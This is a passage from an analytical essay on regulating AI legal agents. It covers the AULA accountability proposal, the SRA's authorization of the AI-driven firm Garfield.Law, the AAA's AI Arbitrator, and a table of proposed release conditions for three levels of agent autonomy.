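
- **A registry** links each AI agent to at least one identified person or organization that answers for it.
- **A smart legal instrument**, a set of legal terms that software can evaluate, defines what the agent may do.
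- **A legal context clause** in that instrument brings in the legislation, regulations and court decisions that apply, as in force when the agent acts.

A law firm could use such a system to register its research agent under the firm's name. The instrument would allow the agent to search and draft, but to file only with a named partner's approval. When the agent tried to file the hauler's answer to a lawsuit, the software would check for that approval and block the filing if there was none. The firm could also revoke the agent's authority entirely.

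This would link a technical permission to the person who gave it, which MCP does not do. The link would be most useful when agents from different organizations deal with each other and nobody knows who is responsible for the other side's agent. It would add less inside a law firm, because the lawyer who signs a filing is already responsible for it and the firm could block unapproved filings with ordinary software.

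The legal context clause is the most ambitious part. To apply the law in force at the time of an act, the software needs a current, dated and reliable copy of that law, which legal agents often lack. If a database is a year late in adding an amendment, as Germany's was for the telecommunications rule, AULA could automatically enforce the old rule and keep an orderly record of doing so.

Some rules are also easier to turn into software than others. A program can check whether a partner approved a filing, but not whether the partner's research was "reasonable under the circumstances." AULA includes both fixed clauses and clauses that software must interpret, and that interpretation could bring back the errors the system is supposed to control.

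Blycha and colleagues argue that legal and economic systems in which people and autonomous machines both take part require some infrastructure of this kind. That claim goes well beyond the evidence. They list a formal specification, an analysis of possible attacks, a basis in legislation and empirical testing as open questions, and acknowledge agents outside the registry as another limit. AULA therefore usefully describes what a complete solution might contain, but a regulator could not adopt it as a release standard today.

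### How Garfield got its authorization

The Solicitors Regulation Authority announced on May 6, 2025, according to Dechert, that it had authorized its first law firm to provide services through AI. The firm, Garfield.Law, helps businesses recover unpaid debts in England and Wales by guiding them through the small claims process, the simplified court procedure for lower-value disputes, up to trial. Its cofounder Philip Young told the Law Gazette that the system takes the facts from the client, writes a letter and sends it back for the client to check.

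Approval took eight months. The regulator, known as the SRA, describes these safeguards in its own announcement:

- The system cannot propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models.
- It takes a step only after the client has approved it.
- Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces.
- The firm has processes for checking quality, protecting confidential information and avoiding conflicts of interest.
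- The firm supervises the system, with closer oversight of claims in the launch phase.
- The firm must have the minimum insurance that the SRA requires of all law firms.

Insurance and accountable solicitors are conditions for any firm, but the ban on proposing case law is specific to the AI software. The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* mentions a further limit, stated on Garfield's website, that Garfield does not advise on the merits of a case.

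The ban deals with fabricated authority by removing the task in which it usually occurs. That is sensible for unpaid invoices, since many of these disputes are about whether the customer received the goods and paid for them. It would not work for the trailer case, where the answer depends partly on how courts have interpreted the leasing statute.

English law lets a business charge another business interest on a late payment at eight percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate, using the base rate in force on the last 30 June or 31 December before the debt became late. An agent that used today's base rate could claim the wrong amount even if it didn't cite any cases. The SRA's announcement does not mention a test for this kind of error, though its review may have covered it.

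The SRA's approval of Garfield applies to the firm rather than to the software. Garfield needed approval because it wanted to operate as a law firm. A company that sells a similar agent to an existing firm does not need the same approval, and one that only gives general legal advice in England may not need authorization at all. The SRA continued "to keep an eye on" Garfield after approving it, according to Young in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, but developers outside the profession have no comparable supervisor.

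### The AI Arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 and at first limited it to construction disputes between two parties with no live witnesses, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It now also handles commercial cases of this kind, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page.

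The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the process:

1. Both parties agree to use the system, and the claimant pays $2,500.
2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and any legal authority.
3. The AI summarizes the submissions, and the parties can comment on the summaries.
4. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs the award.

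No regulator had to approve the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s AI arbitrator before its launch. The AAA set its own conditions, which Didia (2026) presented to the United Nations' trade law body in *Practical Exposure to AI*. They included a narrow initial scope, tests against completed cases and a benchmark of "human parity" rather than perfection. The system was trained on real construction awards, according to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

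Past awards are a reasonable starting point, but agreement with an old award does not prove that a decision is correct. The original arbitrator may have made a mistake, or the law may have changed since. The test cases also have to be kept out of the system's training data. Didia's presentation gives no accuracy figures. The AAA reports savings of 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time, but a system could achieve both while deciding cases badly.

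Under the rules, the AI and the human arbitrator may consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. The system does not need to search for the law itself, because each side has a reason to find the authorities that help it. This works less well if one party has no lawyer or if both miss a recent amendment. A party could also submit an AI-written brief with invented cases, and the rules have no separate step to check that cited authorities exist.

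The human arbitrator is supposed to catch such errors. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that AAA guidance requires arbitrators and lawyers to verify AI outputs against trusted sources. It is unclear how this requirement fits with the limit on what the arbitrator may consider. The sensible reading is that the arbitrator may look up whether a statute is real and current but may not introduce new arguments. The AAA could make that explicit.

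A mistake that gets past the arbitrator is difficult to correct. After the award, the arbitrator can fix only clerical, typographical or calculation errors, and American courts rarely set aside an award just because the arbitrator misread the law. The parties also agree that neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable. In practice, the losing party has little recourse against any human involved, although the AAA says accountability "stays human." Much ordinary arbitration has the same limits, but they make testing before release more important.

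The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell how much the human arbitrator changed, which could matter in court. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect overreliance without an obvious error such as a hallucination. A record of the arbitrator's edits and reading time would provide some evidence of how much the arbitrator relied on the AI. An arbitrator who signs a 20-page draft after two minutes probably hasn't reviewed it, but one who makes no edits may simply agree with it.

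If the AAA offered this service in the EU, the high-risk rules would probably cover it from December 2027, because it helps apply the law to a dispute and the award has legal effect. The human signature would not change its classification.

### Release conditions for three levels of autonomy

Garfield and the AI Arbitrator both limit the task and keep a person involved. How much more a regulator should require depends on who could catch a mistake. In the trailer dispute, for example, an agent might write a memo for the hauler's lawyer, tell the hauler's owner directly whether to stop paying, or file an answer to the finance company's lawsuit without anyone reading it.

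In the table, a condition is a "rule" if it already applies in at least the places named, and a "proposal" if a regulator, court or developer would still have to adopt it.

| Condition | Memo a lawyer reviews | Advice given directly to the public | Filing made without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | **Rule:** the lawyer | **Rule** for regulated law firms; **proposal** for other companies | **Rule** in US federal courts: the person who signs |
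| Check of authorities | **Rule** in US federal and English courts if the research goes into a filing | **Proposal:** a lawyer checks a random sample every month | **Rule** in US federal courts: the signer must make a reasonable inquiry first |
| Authentic, dated text | **Proposal:** the memo links each authority to its source and version | **Proposal:** the agent declines to answer if it cannot retrieve the right version | **Proposal:** software blocks the filing if any authority lacks a verified text and date |
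| Audit record | **Proposal:** a list of sources, searches and failed searches | **Proposal:** a full record, with a copy for the user | **Proposal:** a full record that the user cannot edit |
| Test before release | **Proposal:** 60 answers with no serious error | **Proposal:** 300 answers with no serious error | **Proposal:** 3,000 filings with no serious error |
| Limits on the task | **Proposal:** the firm lists the areas of law it has tested | **Proposal:** only tested areas of law, with a referral to a lawyer for the rest | **Proposal:** standard forms without legal argument |
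| Notice of AI use | **Rule** in some courts if the research goes into a filing | **Rule** in the EU | **Rule** in some courts |
| Insurance | **Rule** for law firms in England and Wales | **Rule** for those firms; **proposal** for other companies | **Proposal:** cover for missed deadlines and other lost rights |
| Changes after release | **Proposal:** repeat the test after a new model or database | **Proposal:** the same, with public reports of serious errors | **Proposal:** stop filing until the new version passes |

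Letting an agent file legal arguments that nobody has reviewed would almost certainly break the signing rule in US federal courts, and meeting the proposed conditions would not make it lawful. Courts would first have to decide that testing the software can replace a person's inquiry into each document. They might accept that for a change of address, but probably not for a motion to dismiss.

The test sizes are based on the rule that if a random sample of *n* answers contains no serious errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. A test of 60 answers with no serious errors therefore supports a limit of about 5 percent, 300 answers about 1 percent, and 3,000 filings about 0.1 percent. A serious error means a wrong central conclusion, or an authority that doesn't exist, was not in force on the relevant date or doesn't support the claim. The limits are a matter of judgment, and a regulator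 could reasonably choose others.

Passing is harder than these limits suggest. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1 percent would have only about a 74 percent chance of giving 300 answers without a serious error. Current agents are far from that error rate on difficult research, where their answers often lack essential points. An agent would have a much better chance with a narrow set of questions, such as whether a tenant's notice period has ended.

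Narrow tasks also take less work to test. Legal Research Bench required four hours per question, and at that rate 300 questions would take 1,200 hours and 3,000 would take 12,000. A company could test standard forms with far less work, because software can compare most of the entries with known answers.

The second column is the hardest to get right. Strict conditions could leave some people with no advice, which may be worse than advice that is usually correct. A regulator could therefore accept a higher error rate for a letter about a small deposit than for advice on whether to leave a home. But it should still require the service to use legal texts that carry a date and to admit when the right text is missing, since neither requirement makes the service much less useful to someone with a simple question.

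An agent can also move from one column to another without a formal decision to release it. Walker warns that simple automations tend to expand into areas where mistakes are more serious. A firm may approve an agent to write memos and later let it email them to clients to save time. The agent then gives clients advice that no lawyer has read, even though the software is the same. New permissions should therefore trigger a new test, just as a new model should. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* says that many organizations have no repeatable process for retesting a system after an upgrade, and some don't even know which model their tools use.
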